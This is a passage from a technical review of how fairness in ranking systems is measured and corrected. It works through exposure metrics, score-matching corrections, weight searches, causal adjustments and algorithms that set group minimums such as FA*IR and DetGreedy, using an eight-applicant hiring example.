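expected exposure loss = sum of (expected exposure − target exposure)²

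If two candidates are equally relevant, each has a target exposure of (1 + 0.63)/2 = 0.82. A fixed order misses this target by 0.18 for each candidate and has a loss of 0.07, while choosing the order by coin toss has a loss of 0. Expanding the square splits the loss into a part that grows as exposure becomes more concentrated, a part that falls as exposure follows relevance more closely, and a constant, so one can report the two aims separately.

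The loss depends heavily on how finely one grades relevance. If each of the six job seekers' relevance figures is a separate grade, the ideal system sorts by them, and the list that gives the women 45% less exposure has no loss. If the only grades are "suitable" and "unsuitable" and all six are suitable, the target exposure is 0.55 for everyone.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum proposed a measure that compares the exposure each item accumulates over a series of rankings with the system's own estimates of the item's relevance. Raj and Ekstrand recommend it when judgements of true relevance are scarce. But the measure can't detect errors in the system's estimates, so it would miss a markdown like the one above.

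### How far the measures agree

Kuhlman and colleagues prove that measures of equal representation largely agree if a favoured group's chance of appearing is highest in first place and never rises further down the list, with the reverse for a disfavoured group. Under this assumption, exposure difference, pairwise difference and the measures of Yang and Stoyanovich all reach their fairest value at the same point. They also rise and fall together, although the proof of this leaves out pairwise difference, which behaved similarly in experiments. Skew is an exception because it can be negative. In the table above, the alternating order scores best on NDKL, the exposure ratio and the share of pairs. The proof does not cover measures that use merit.

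The measures gave more conflicting results on real systems. Raj and Ekstrand used entries from the 2019 and 2020 fair-ranking contests at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The entrants ranked scholarly articles, which the organisers grouped by the economic development level of their authors. Raj and Ekstrand also tested four book recommenders, with women authors as the protected group. The measures ordered the systems in substantially different ways, and measures that gave similar orderings on one data set often gave different ones on another. Expected exposure loss and AWRF with equal shares as its target were the most consistent pair. Some of the comparisons were very small, since four recommenders form only six pairs. A later version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), covers three tasks and also tests how sensitive the measures are to their settings.

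Missing labels are a serious problem for some measures. The book data did not include every author's gender. Yang and Stoyanovich's formulas rate a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair, and Raj and Ekstrand excluded these formulas from their experiments because of this and other failures. Ratios fail when a list contains nobody from the group in the denominator. Researchers usually count items without relevance judgements as irrelevant, which biases the merit-based measures.

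List length and group size also affect the results. Schumacher and colleagues tested eleven measures against thirteen properties that one might want, such as giving the worst possible list the same value whatever its length. The prefix measures and AWRF had only one of the properties, a fixed range of values. The exposure ratio does not have a constant worst value either. In the cases below, every woman is below every man:

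| Candidates | Women | Exposure ratio | Mixed pairs with the woman above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.54 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.62 | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.40 | 0% |

The ratio is better for ten women at the bottom of a list of 100 than for the four women in the score order, three of whom are above at least one man. An auditor who relied on the ratio could overlook the worst treatment of a small minority. The share of pairs does not have this defect, but it gives a swap between places 99 and 100 the same weight as one between places 1 and 2. It also requires everyone in the pool to appear in the list. Schumacher and colleagues found the exposure measures more suitable for searches that return only a few people from a large pool. With these measures, for example, adding a man at the bottom of the list always counts slightly against women, as it should.

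### Inequality within groups

Group averages can hide large differences between members of the same group. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared individual and group measures of fairness to users and found no individual measure that could reliably replace a group measure, so both kinds have to be checked.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, combine them by borrowing the generalised entropy index from welfare economics. For values of α other than 0 and 1, it is

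GEI(α) = average over providers of [(exposure / mean exposure)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1))

The generalized entropy index measures how unequally exposure is divided among providers, and is 0 when everyone has equal exposure. A small value of its parameter α gives more weight to providers who get very little exposure, and a large value gives more weight to those who get a great deal. The index is the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within groups. The between-group part is the value the index would have if every provider received their group's average exposure.

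Total inequality among the eight applicants is 0.094 at α = 2 whichever order the officer picks, because the same eight exposures occur in every order. Inequality between men and women makes up 24% of the total in the score order and 8% in the alternating order. Alternating the sexes removes about two thirds of the inequality between them but adds an equal amount among applicants of the same sex. To reduce the total, the officer has to draw the order at random or change how people read the list.

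Li and colleagues applied the index to two recommenders and eight fairness methods, using data on video games, game publishers and breweries. Changing α often reversed the order of two methods, and methods with similar total inequality could differ in whether it lay between or within groups. The researchers grouped providers by catalogue size and demand for their items, so the results don't show how the methods treat women or minorities. At α = 0, a provider with no exposure makes the index infinite unless one adds a small constant, and the result then depends on that constant.

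### Comparing people with the same qualifications

A gap in exposure can come from differences in legitimate qualifications, and a list without a gap can still put women below equally qualified men. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a test called CONDOR for an auditor who can see the candidates' features, their groups and the final ranking, but not the scoring formula. The test removes from both rank and group membership whatever the legitimate features can predict. It then checks whether the remainders are related, using distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. If they are related, rank depends on group even among candidates with the same qualifications.

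Ranking by score would satisfy this condition, because the three marks fully determine the order. This would hold even if the marks undervalued every woman, since the auditor has accepted them as legitimate. A rule that alternates the sexes would violate the condition, even if it corrected a real bias. With eight applicants, the test could hardly detect either situation. Ferrara warns that common fairness measures often flag random differences in small groups, and proposes reporting the smallest gap that a sample of a given size could reveal.

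Another way to measure unfairness is to change a candidate's apparent group and run the ranking again. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compares the two rankings by the overlap between their top-k lists, the average number of places candidates move, and a correlation that shows which group gains. If the change replaced e with f in the top four, the lists would share three of the five people who appear in either, an overlap of 0.6. None of the three measures weights places by exposure, so moving from first place to second counts as much as moving from 51st to 52nd.

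Auditors who can't see any of the candidates' features can use the test in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021), which compares the ranking with the candidates' later outcomes. If women in fifth place regularly had better outcomes than men in fourth, the ranking would be undervaluing women. The basic version of the test assumes that rank does not itself affect the outcome, which may be true of job performance but is not true of getting an interview.

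### Choosing the target

Measures of representation need a target, which the formulas do not supply. Geyik and colleagues mention the make-up of a population, a legal requirement and a voluntary commitment as possible sources. The choice of target affects the result. If women were 40% of the people qualified for the course instead of half, their Skew@4 in the alternating order would be 0.22, a mild advantage, instead of 0. Using the applicant pool as the target is risky because the pool itself may be skewed. If an unwelcoming advertisement had kept women down to two of the eight applicants, one woman in the first four would meet the target exactly.

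Exposure in proportion to merit is also a choice of target. It would give o, who has 4 points, 29% of the exposure of b, who has 14, but an officer who considers o unqualified might prefer to give o none. The result also depends on whether the scores are accurate. If every woman's score is three quarters of what it should be, the women's true average is 10 and the merit ratio is 0.95. The alternating order's exposure per merit then falls from 1.09 to 0.82, which means it gives women too little exposure rather than too much.

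## Correcting the scores or the scoring formula

If biased scores put the wrong people at the top of a ranking, the most direct remedy is to correct the scores and keep sorting by them. One can adjust the finished scores or change the formula that produces them. Both require deciding how the scores are wrong, and this decision often determines who gets an interview.

### Matching candidates by rank within their group

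The simplest adjustment compares each candidate with their own group. The best woman gets the same score as the best man, the second-best woman the same as the second-best man, and so on. The groups then have identical score distributions. This adjustment makes sense if any gap between the groups' original scores is an error (the "we're all equal" assumption).

Someone still has to choose the shared scores. One earlier proposal moved everyone to the privileged group's distribution. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, instead use the distribution with the smallest total squared distance from those of all the groups, called the barycentre. They move each group there by optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. For two groups of equal size, the shared score is the average of the two people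 who hold the same rank:

| Rank within group | Man | Woman | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b (14) | d (11) | 12.5 |
| 2 | c (12) | f (8) | 10 |
| 3 | e (10) | k (7) | 8.5 |
| 4 | l (6) | o (4) | 5 |

If the officer breaks each tie in favour of the higher original score, the result is the alternating order. Any other set of shared scores would give the same order, because only rank within the group counts. The choice of shared scores matters when a fixed cut-off decides the outcome, as in lending. With a cut-off of 9, four of the eight would pass on the shared scores above, six if everyone moved to the men's distribution, and two if everyone moved to the women's.

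An officer who thinks that only part of the gap is an error can move the groups part of the way, by a fraction θ:

new score = (1 − θ) × original score + θ × shared score

At θ = 0 the officer accepts the scores as they are, and at θ = 1 the groups' scores match fully. Applicant d passes c once θ exceeds 0.29, and f passes e once it exceeds 0.57. An officer who attributes half of the gap to error (θ = 0.5) would therefore rank d second but still interview e instead of f.

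Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann regard the choice of θ as a value judgement. They suggest that a legal standard could guide it, such as the American rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The method needs only the scores and group labels, so a bank could apply it to credit scores it buys from another company. It keeps the order within each group, but people can still end up ranked below lower scorers from another group. When the groups' score distributions differ, giving everyone the same score is the only way to match the distributions, treat similar scores similarly and prevent such overtaking all at once.

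This method works poorly with small groups. If the officer divided the eight applicants by race as well as sex, four of the six groups would have only one member, who would be both the best and the worst in the group. Full matching can also hurt a usually disadvantaged group by lowering its scores when it does unexpectedly well. Zehlike and colleagues therefore advise checking each group's raw scores before setting θ.

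### Estimating the size of a markdown

Rank matching discards all differences between the groups' distributions. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues make a more limited correction for rankings learned from clicks in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023). They assume that users' clicks reflect the multiplicative markdown β described earlier, so dividing the marked-down group's scores by β would undo the bias.

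β is hard to find because experimenters can't move a candidate to another group, as they can move an item to another position to measure position bias. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore assume that relevance has the same distribution in both groups, and choose the β that makes the distribution of corrected scores most similar to the other group's. They measure similarity by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any score, between the fractions of the two groups that score at or below it.

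Eight applicants are far too few to estimate β precisely. Any value between 0.58 and 0.80 fits their scores equally well. Within that range, f always gets an interview instead of e, but d's corrected score ranges from just under 14 to almost 19, so it is unclear whether d or b should come first.

Vardasbi and colleagues solve this problem by pooling the results of many searches. The groups then need to be equal only on average, so women can still be the better candidates for one job and men for another. In an experiment on Yahoo! web-search data, pools of fewer than about ten searches produced worse rankings than no correction at all. When the markdown was more severe, the pools needed about 100 searches. The searches in a pool should also have similar markdowns, although the correction still helped when half of them had a β of 0.6 and half 0.8.

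The researchers tested the correction by taking data with known relevance, imposing a markdown with some random variation, and trying to recover the original order. The table shows results for an average β of 0.6. A list's value is its discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places, as a share of the best possible.

| Data | Estimated β | Value before correction | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
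| Yahoo! web search | 0.63 | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| MSLR web search | 0.65 | 0.780 | 0.966 |
| Indian engineering entrance exam | 0.55 | 0.970 | 0.985 |

The correction also helped models trained on the biased scores. On the Yahoo! data, it raised the value of their rankings from 0.580 to 0.645, almost the 0.649 that a model trained on unbiased data achieved. On the MSLR data, it raised the value from 0.265 to 0.309, compared with 0.320 for unbiased data. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap is larger on the MSLR data because its groups were less alike. The true relevance of its marked-down documents was on average 2.2 times that of the others, while the two groups in the Yahoo! data were nearly equal.

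The groups in the web-search data are artificial. The researchers created 32 test cases by splitting documents by numerical features, such as feature 426 of the Yahoo! data. The correction improved the ranking in all but two. Both failures involved feature 5 of the Yahoo! data, where the marked-down group's true average relevance was only 0.3 times that of the other group, so the correction raised documents that deserved their low places. The method still helped when this ratio was 0.45, so it can tolerate quite large violations of its assumption. But an employer who sees only clicks can't calculate the ratio.

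Vardasbi and colleagues argue that without a specific reason to expect a difference, equal distributions are the only reasonable assumption. In their experiments, they created the bias with the same formula that the correction inverts. The results therefore show that the method can recover β if the formula is right and the groups are similar enough, but they don't show whether real users behave as the model assumes.

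### Searching for fairer weights

Both of these corrections treat candidates differently according to their group. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, notes that this can create legal risks, and prefers to look for a fairer formula that applies to everyone. The officer's formula gives equal weight to three marks, which Zehlike and colleagues list in their survey:

| Applicant | Grades | Verbal | Mathematics |
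|---|---|---|---|
| b (man) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| c (man) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| d (woman) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| e (man) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| f (woman) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| k (woman) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| l (man) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| o (woman) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Asudeh and colleagues built a system for this kind of search. The user proposes weights and a fairness test, which can be any test that a ranked list either passes or fails. If the list fails, the system suggests the nearest weights that produce a passing list. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the same order as weights of 100, 100 and 100, so only the proportions between weights matter. They therefore treat each set of weights as an arrow and define the distance between two sets as the angle between their arrows. With two marks, for example, equal weights are 45° from a formula that ignores one mark.

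Suppose the officer wants a woman in one of the first two places. Applicants c and d have equal grades, but d has one more point in the verbal test and two fewer in mathematics. They tie when the verbal test has twice the weight of mathematics. The tying weights closest to the original formula are 1 for grades, 1.2 for the verbal test and 0.6 for mathematics, which are at an angle of 15° to the original weights. Shifting any more weight from mathematics to the verbal test puts d second.

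Getting two women into the first four is much harder. The men b, c and e score at least as high as the women f, k and o on every mark, so any of these women who reaches the first four normally ranks below all three men. The only exception is a formula that ranks by grades alone, which ties e and f for fourth place. This formula is 55° from the original, and it puts two women in the first four only if the officer breaks the tie in f's favour.

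When each candidate has two marks, Asudeh and colleagues find the nearest weights by turning an arrow, whose direction represents the two weights, from one axis to the other. Each pair of candidates changes order at most once, and a candidate who is better on both marks always stays ahead. The algorithm therefore only has to test the new list at the angles where a pair changes order. In an experiment with 4,000 people, 450,000 of the roughly 8 million pairs changed order.

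The search takes much longer with more marks. For n candidates and d marks, the number of regions with different orders can grow in proportion to n^(2(d−1)), which is n⁴ for three marks. Asudeh and colleagues therefore divide the possible weights into small cells and store an approximately nearest passing formula for each cell. Looking up an answer then takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. For a data set of 1.3 million flights with three marks, they prepared the cells using a random sample of 1,000 flights, which took 21 minutes. All the stored formulas also passed the test on the full data.

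Asudeh and colleagues also tried 100 random formulas on records of criminal defendants, and required that African Americans make up no more than 60% of the top 30% of the list. Fifty-two formulas passed, and the system found an alternative for each of the other 48. Each alternative was within about 34° of the formula it replaced, and 38 were within 23°. In another experiment, the formula gave younger people higher scores, and the fairness test limited how many of them could rank near the top. Only formulas that gave age almost no weight could pass.

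Cai extends the search to several protected groups and pays more attention to ties. A formula counts as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties satisfies all the group limits. Finding such a way can be hard when people belong to many overlapping groups. Cai proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two marks, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. But the search can be fast with few groups and a short list, because tied candidates with the same group memberships are interchangeable. Cai's algorithm for two marks was up to 50 times faster than the one by Asudeh and colleagues.

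Cai also changes the meaning of "nearest". One option is to minimise the total change in the weights, expressed as percentages. Putting a woman in the first two places this way raises the verbal weight from 33% to 44%, lowers mathematics to 22% and leaves grades at 33%. But c and d tie at these weights, and a tiny move back towards the original formula puts c ahead. The other option is to minimise how much the selected group's total score falls under the original formula. Replacing c with d reduces the total of the first two from 26 to 25, a loss of 3.8%. All weights that select the same people give the same loss, so the officer can choose weights well away from any tie.

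A fair formula close to the original may not exist. Cai tested 50 random formulas with six marks on the defendant data, with limits on the number of African Americans, men and African-American men among the first 50 places. Of the 50, 45 failed to meet these limits. The search could repair two of them when each weight could change by up to 2.5 percentage points, seven when it could change by up to 5 points, and 16 when it could change by up to 7.5 points. Measured by the original formula, the loss from the repairs was small, averaging about 2.5% when the largest changes were allowed. Cai suggests that a failed search may mean that the original principle for choosing the weights was wrong.

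### Removing the effects of group membership

A weight search does not account for why women have lower mathematics marks. In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) start with a causal model, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. They use it to estimate the score each person would have had as a member of a single reference group, such as Black women, and the officer sorts by these estimated scores. Differences between individuals that the model does not explain stay in the scores.

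One example from Yang and colleagues is an imaginary removal company that ranks job applicants by a qualification score. Being a man raises the score by 0.12 directly. It also raises weight-lifting ability by 1 point, which adds another 0.8 to the score, so men have a total advantage of 0.92. If the company regards weight-lifting ability as a legitimate requirement, which they call a resolving variable, the method keeps each applicant's actual ability and removes only the 0.12. If the company doesn't accept ability as a reason for the gap, the method also recalculates each applicant's ability and removes the full 0.92.

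The data can't show which variables are resolving, so whoever sets up the ranking has to decide this in advance, along with which groups to protect, on legal, ethical or social grounds. The same variable can be resolving for one trait but not for another. For example, a company could accept strength as a reason for differences between men and women but not between racial groups. The model can also include an extra effect for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, since Black women, for instance, may face more than the sum of the disadvantages of being Black and being a woman.

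Among the eight applicants, the men lead by an average of 0.5 points in grades, 0.75 in the verbal test and 1.75 in mathematics. Suppose that these gaps are entirely effects of sex. The officer can then remove any of them by adding the same amount to every woman's total:

| Gaps the officer removes | Points added for each woman | First four places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | b, c, d, e |
| Mathematics | 1.75 | b, d, c, e |
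| Mathematics and verbal | 2.5 | b, d, c, f |
| All three | 3 | b and d (tied), c, f |

Whether applicant f gets an interview therefore depends on whether the officer considers the verbal gap legitimate. This decision is explicit in a causal model but hidden in the choice of a single θ or β.

Yang and colleagues prove that their rankings meet their definition of fairness if the causal model is correct and the data are sufficient to estimate its effects. An unmeasured influence on both strength and the qualification score, such as earlier training, could make the estimates wrong. If a company uses the corrected scores to train a ranking model, it also has to correct the data of new applicants, or the guarantee may no longer hold.

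### Reordering people within the same group

A correction meant to close a gap between men and women can also change which women come first. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, measured this effect in classifiers, which also give each person a score that can be sorted. They trained neural networks on five data sets, applied seven fairness methods, and compared the rankings before and after. Their measure was the Kendall correlation:

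τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that nobody has changed places, and 0 means that half of all pairs have changed order, as they would on average in a random shuffle. The table gives the correlations within the protected group for the four methods that changed the scores. Learning fair representations and disparate impact remover alter the training data, while adversarial debiasing and the meta fair classifier build fairness into training.

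| Data (protected group) | Fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes (women) | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Reoffending (African Americans) | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Dutch occupations (women) | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Bar exam (non-white students) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.87 |
| School mathematics (boys) | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

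The learning fair representations method ordered the women in the income and occupation data almost at random. On the bar-exam data, the meta fair classifier nearly reversed the order of the non-white students. Even a correlation of 0.73 means about one pair in seven changed order. The order within the other group also changed, often to a similar extent.

The result for the disparate impact remover is surprising because this method matches the groups' distributions while keeping everyone's order within their group. But it changes the training data, and a model trained on the altered data can still order people differently within a group. Matching the finished scores, as Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann do, avoids this problem. Dividing one group's scores by β or adding a fixed amount to every woman's total also keeps the order within each group, but changing the weights does not. If the officer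 ranks by grades alone to get f into the first four, c moves above b, although both are men and b has the higher total.

The other three methods in the experiment changed only the final yes-or-no decisions, so their correlations were all 1. This figure is too favourable to equalised odds post-processing, because that method changes decisions at random within each group and can reject someone while accepting a lower scorer from the same group.

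Reordering people within a group may be justified when bias affects some members of the group more than others. If a hiring score undervalues women with career breaks more than other women, for example, a good correction should move them up past some of those other women. Goethals and colleagues prove that if bias leaves the order within each group intact, the best fair decisions come from using the original scores with a separate cut-off for each group. In that case, reordering has no purpose.

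Goethals and colleagues' accuracy results give this defence limited support. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On the income data, adversarial debiasing raised this figure from 0.81 to 0.83 for women and from 0.83 to 0.84 for men. On the school data, it lowered the figure for boys from 0.82 to 0.76. Learning fair representations reduced the figure for women in the income data to 0.50, no better than guessing. These figures are calculated from the recorded outcomes, so if those outcomes are biased, a better order could look worse.

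Some of the reordering may be unrelated to fairness, because two equally accurate models can rank the same people differently. Goethals and colleagues recommend against adopting a method that changes the scores unless it improves the ranking within each group or there is reason to suspect bias within groups. They make an exception where the law forbids separate cut-offs or the decision-maker doesn't know who belongs to which group.

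## Requiring a minimum share of each group near the top

A designer can also leave the scores alone and restrict the ranking itself. The usual restriction is a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix of the list (the top 1, the top 2, and so on), and an algorithm then looks for the best ranking that meets it. Two rules with the same target share can have very different results, because one may allow shortfalls that the other forbids.

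### Allowing for chance

The algorithm FA\*IR allows any shortfall that could easily arise by chance. It uses the coin-toss test described earlier, with the target share as the chance that each toss picks the protected group. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) rejects a prefix if the chance of the tosses producing that few protected candidates or fewer is at most 10%.

If the target share of women is one half, filling each place by coin toss would produce three men in the first three places 12.5% of the time, so a list can start with three men. It would produce four men in the first four places only 6.25% of the time, so the first four must include at least one woman. The table compares these minimums with a strict half, rounded down, and with the eight applicants.

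| Length of prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Strict minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Women in the score order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Women in the alternating order | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The score order passes FA\*IR's test, so the algorithm would not change it, even though the order fails the strict rule at the second and fourth places. Raising FA\*IR's target to 60% makes no difference. At 70%, its minimums happen to equal those the strict rule sets for a target of one half, and the algorithm returns the alternating order. An officer who wants women to get half of the interviews therefore can't rely on setting FA\*IR's target to one half.

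Another problem is that a fair list is more likely to fail the longer it is, because every prefix is tested. A list generated by coin tosses would fail somewhere 9% of the time if it had eight places and 15% of the time if it had twelve. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues correct for this by making each test more lenient, so that a fair list fails 10% of the time overall. With a target of one half, the significance level for each test drops from 0.1 to 0.031 for a list of 40 and to 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. This weakens the protection at the top of the list, where it matters most. In the list of 1,000, the first six places can all go to men.

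FA\*IR sorts protected and other candidates into separate queues. For each place in the list, it takes the best remaining protected candidate if the minimum requires one, and otherwise the best remaining candidate from either queue. Candidates stay in order within their group, so they can lose a place only to someone from the other group.

One experiment used data on about 18,000 criminal defendants to list the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending. African Americans were 51% of the defendants but 25% of the list. With a target of 50%, FA\*IR raised their share to 46% and reduced the list's discounted value by 1.4%. Giving both groups the same score distribution raised the share to 51% and reduced the value by 2.2%. These average losses were small, but individual losses could be large. Under FA\*IR, the defendant most disadvantaged relative to lower scorers ranked above them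 dropped 319 places.

### A strict minimum

Geyik and colleagues chose strict proportions for LinkedIn, partly because they are easier to explain than a significance test. Their algorithm, DetGreedy, multiplies each group's target share by the length of each prefix, then rounds down to get the group's minimum and up to get its maximum. If any groups are about to miss their minimum, the next place goes to the best candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it goes to the best candidate from any group still below its maximum.

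With a target of one half for each sex, DetGreedy ranks the eight applicants as follows:

| Place | Minimum and maximum per sex | Best man and woman left | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | b (14), d (11) | b | higher score |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | c (12), d (11) | d | women below minimum |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | c (12), f (8) | c | higher score |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | e (10), f (8) | f | women below minimum |
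| 5 | 2 and 3 | e (10), k (7) | e | higher score |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | l (6), k (7) | k | women below minimum |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | l (6), o (4) | l | higher score |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | o (4) | o | only one left |

The result is the alternating order. Its first four applicants total 45 points instead of 47, because f replaces e. Swapping c and d does not change this total, which does not depend on the order within the first four.

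Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets its minimums with up to three groups. With four or more it can fail, because it may give early places to groups that don't need them yet. Suppose four groups have targets of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two best candidates come from the two small groups. Every group's minimum is zero for the first two places, so DetGreedy gives those places to the two best candidates. The top three must include a member of each large group, but only one place is left.

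The variant DetCons looks ahead. When no group is about to miss its minimum, it calculates a deadline for every group that is still below its maximum:

deadline = (target share × current place, rounded up) / target share

At the first place, the deadline is 2.5 for the large groups and 10 for the small ones. DetCons picks from the group with the earliest deadline, so the first two places go to the large groups. This rule can rank a weak candidate above a much stronger one just because the weak candidate's group has a deadline a fraction of a place earlier. DetRelaxed therefore rounds deadlines up to whole places and picks the highest scorer among the groups that share the earliest rounded deadline.

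In simulations with two to ten groups and a million ranking tasks for each number of groups, DetCons and DetRelaxed never missed a minimum, although nobody has proved that they always meet the minimums with more than three groups. DetGreedy missed more minimums as the number of groups grew, but its lists had the highest value. Geyik and colleagues proved that a fourth algorithm, DetConstSort, meets every minimum for any number of groups. It adds a candidate from a group only when that group's minimum rises, then moves stronger candidates up as long as nobody they pass falls below the position by which their group needs them. LinkedIn, which needed to balance only gender, deployed DetGreedy.

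### Candidates who belong to several groups

Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, study the general problem. For every prefix and every group, the user sets two limits:

minimum ≤ number of group members in the prefix ≤ maximum

The task is to find the most valuable list that meets all of these limits. With only two groups, such as men and women, a maximum for one is also a minimum for the other. If nobody belongs to more than one group, an efficient algorithm can find the best list for any number of groups.

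The problem is much harder when groups overlap. If a candidate can belong to three or more groups, such as women, Black applicants and people over 50, deciding whether any list meets the limits is NP-hard. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi offer a fast approximation algorithm for problems that have only maximums and enough suitable candidates at every step. If each candidate belongs to at most three groups, the resulting ranking has at least a fifth of the best possible value, but it may exceed the maximums by up to a factor of two. Celis and colleagues expect much better results in practice, since the worst cases occur only when valuable candidates belong to many groups. Geyik and colleagues avoid overlap by treating each combination, such as women over 50, as a separate group, but this multiplies the number of groups.

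Overlap between groups can also cause unfairness within them. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues lists the eight applicants' race as well as their sex. Applicants b, d, e and o are White, c and f are Asian, and k and l are Black. Suppose the officer wants the four interviews to include at least two women and one member of each racial group. The highest-scoring set that meets both requirements is b, c, d and k, with 44 points. Applicant f, with 8 points, loses her interview to k, another woman, who has 7. The officer prefers k because she counts as both a woman and a Black applicant, which leaves another place free for a high scorer. In every set of four that meets both requirements, somebody loses an interview to a lower scorer of the same sex or race.

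*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) shows that these losses tend to fall on the groups with the lowest scores. In its example, twelve candidates compete for four committee places, with similar requirements for sex and race. The set with the highest total score, 373, includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates, but leaves out the two best women, the two best Black candidates and the two best Asian candidates. Another set totals 372 and includes the best man, the best woman, the best White candidate and the best Black candidate.

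To find such sets, they measure each group's treatment by a ratio:

in-group fairness = lowest score accepted from the group / highest score rejected from the group

For the women in the interview example, this ratio is 7/8. The method first makes the lowest ratio of any group as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. One test ranked 5,110 people by their number of medical visits and set minimums for eight racial and two age groups. Before the correction, some ratios were below 0.1. The minimums alone reduced the total score of the selected people by 28% to 34%, depending on list length, and balancing the groups reduced it by another 1% to 7%. These losses are far larger than those in the FA\*IR experiment, which protected one group at a time.

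### How far a candidate can fall

The 319-place drop raises the question of how far any one person should fall for the sake of balance. In *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020) measure the worst drop by dividing each candidate's new place by the old one and taking the largest result. In the alternating order the figure is 1.5, because c falls from second to third.

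They also prove how far a candidate must fall in the worst case. Suppose the best 100 candidates are all men and the rule gives men half of the places in every part of the list. The 100 men then need about 200 places, so any algorithm that follows the rule must move the last of them from 100th to about 200th. If the rule reserved only a fifth of the places for women, the men would need about 125 places, and the last man would fall to about 1.25 times his old place. The limit follows from the rule, so an employer can calculate it before ranking anyone.

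Their own algorithm comes close to this limit. It first spreads out the original list, leaving gaps at regular intervals, then fills them with candidates from further down whose groups need more places. It is also designed to balance every stretch of a given length, not just those that start at the top, so that the list stays balanced if the first few candidates turn down an interview.

### Panels of judges and traits such as age

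When several interviewers each rank the candidates, an employer may want one balanced list that is as close as possible to all of theirs. *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each candidate moves. An earlier method balanced each interviewer's list separately and chose the one closest to all the originals. That list could be up to three times as far from the originals as the best balanced list. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds the best balanced shortlist exactly. For a ranking of all candidates, the paper reduces the worst case from three times as far to twice as far, and the results in its experiments were nearly optimal.

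All of these rules need distinct groups. An employer who wants to protect older applicants would have to pick a cut-off such as 50, which treats people of 49 and 51 differently but people of 51 and 64 alike. *Fair Bubble Sort* instead limits the correlation between age and position in the ranking. It swaps neighbours in the list, choosing only swaps that reduce the correlation, until the correlation is small enough. The paper proves that this reverses as few pairs of candidates as possible. The proof does not apply in general when a reversal counts for more the further apart the two candidates' scores are.

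However, the method doesn't guarantee anything about the top of the list, because a swap near the bottom reduces the correlation as much as one near the top. Applied to the sex of the eight applicants, it could stop at the ranking b c d f k o e l, where women are above men in exactly half of the mixed pairs but men still hold the first two places.

### When a minimum improves the selection

A minimum cannot raise the total score of the people at the top, but it can raise their true quality if the scores are biased. In the eight-applicant example, interviewing f instead of e gains 0.7 points if women's totals are three quarters of what they should be, and loses 2 points if the scores are right. An officer who considers only these two possibilities, and cares only about quality, should therefore require two women if the chance that women's totals are too low is above 75%.

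Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse a simpler minimum, the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League introduced in 2002. It required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for every head-coach vacancy. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies later adopted versions that also count women. Supporters argue that bias keeps good candidates off shortlists. Critics answer that the strongest candidates may all belong to the majority despite the bias, especially if few minority candidates apply.

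Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of a biased hiring committee, described earlier, makes this dispute precise. The rule changes the shortlist only if the committee would have chosen nobody from the minority. The best minority candidate then replaces the weakest finalist. This raises the shortlist's expected quality if, in cases where the committee rates the newcomer below that finalist, the newcomer has higher potential on average.

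Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an exact condition that depends on the markdown, the relative size of the groups, the number of finalists and the shape of the power law. For a large pool and the power law used earlier (δ = 1), reserving one place helps only if minority candidates receive less than the following share of the score they deserve:

| Minority applicants compared with majority applicants | Two finalists | Four finalists |
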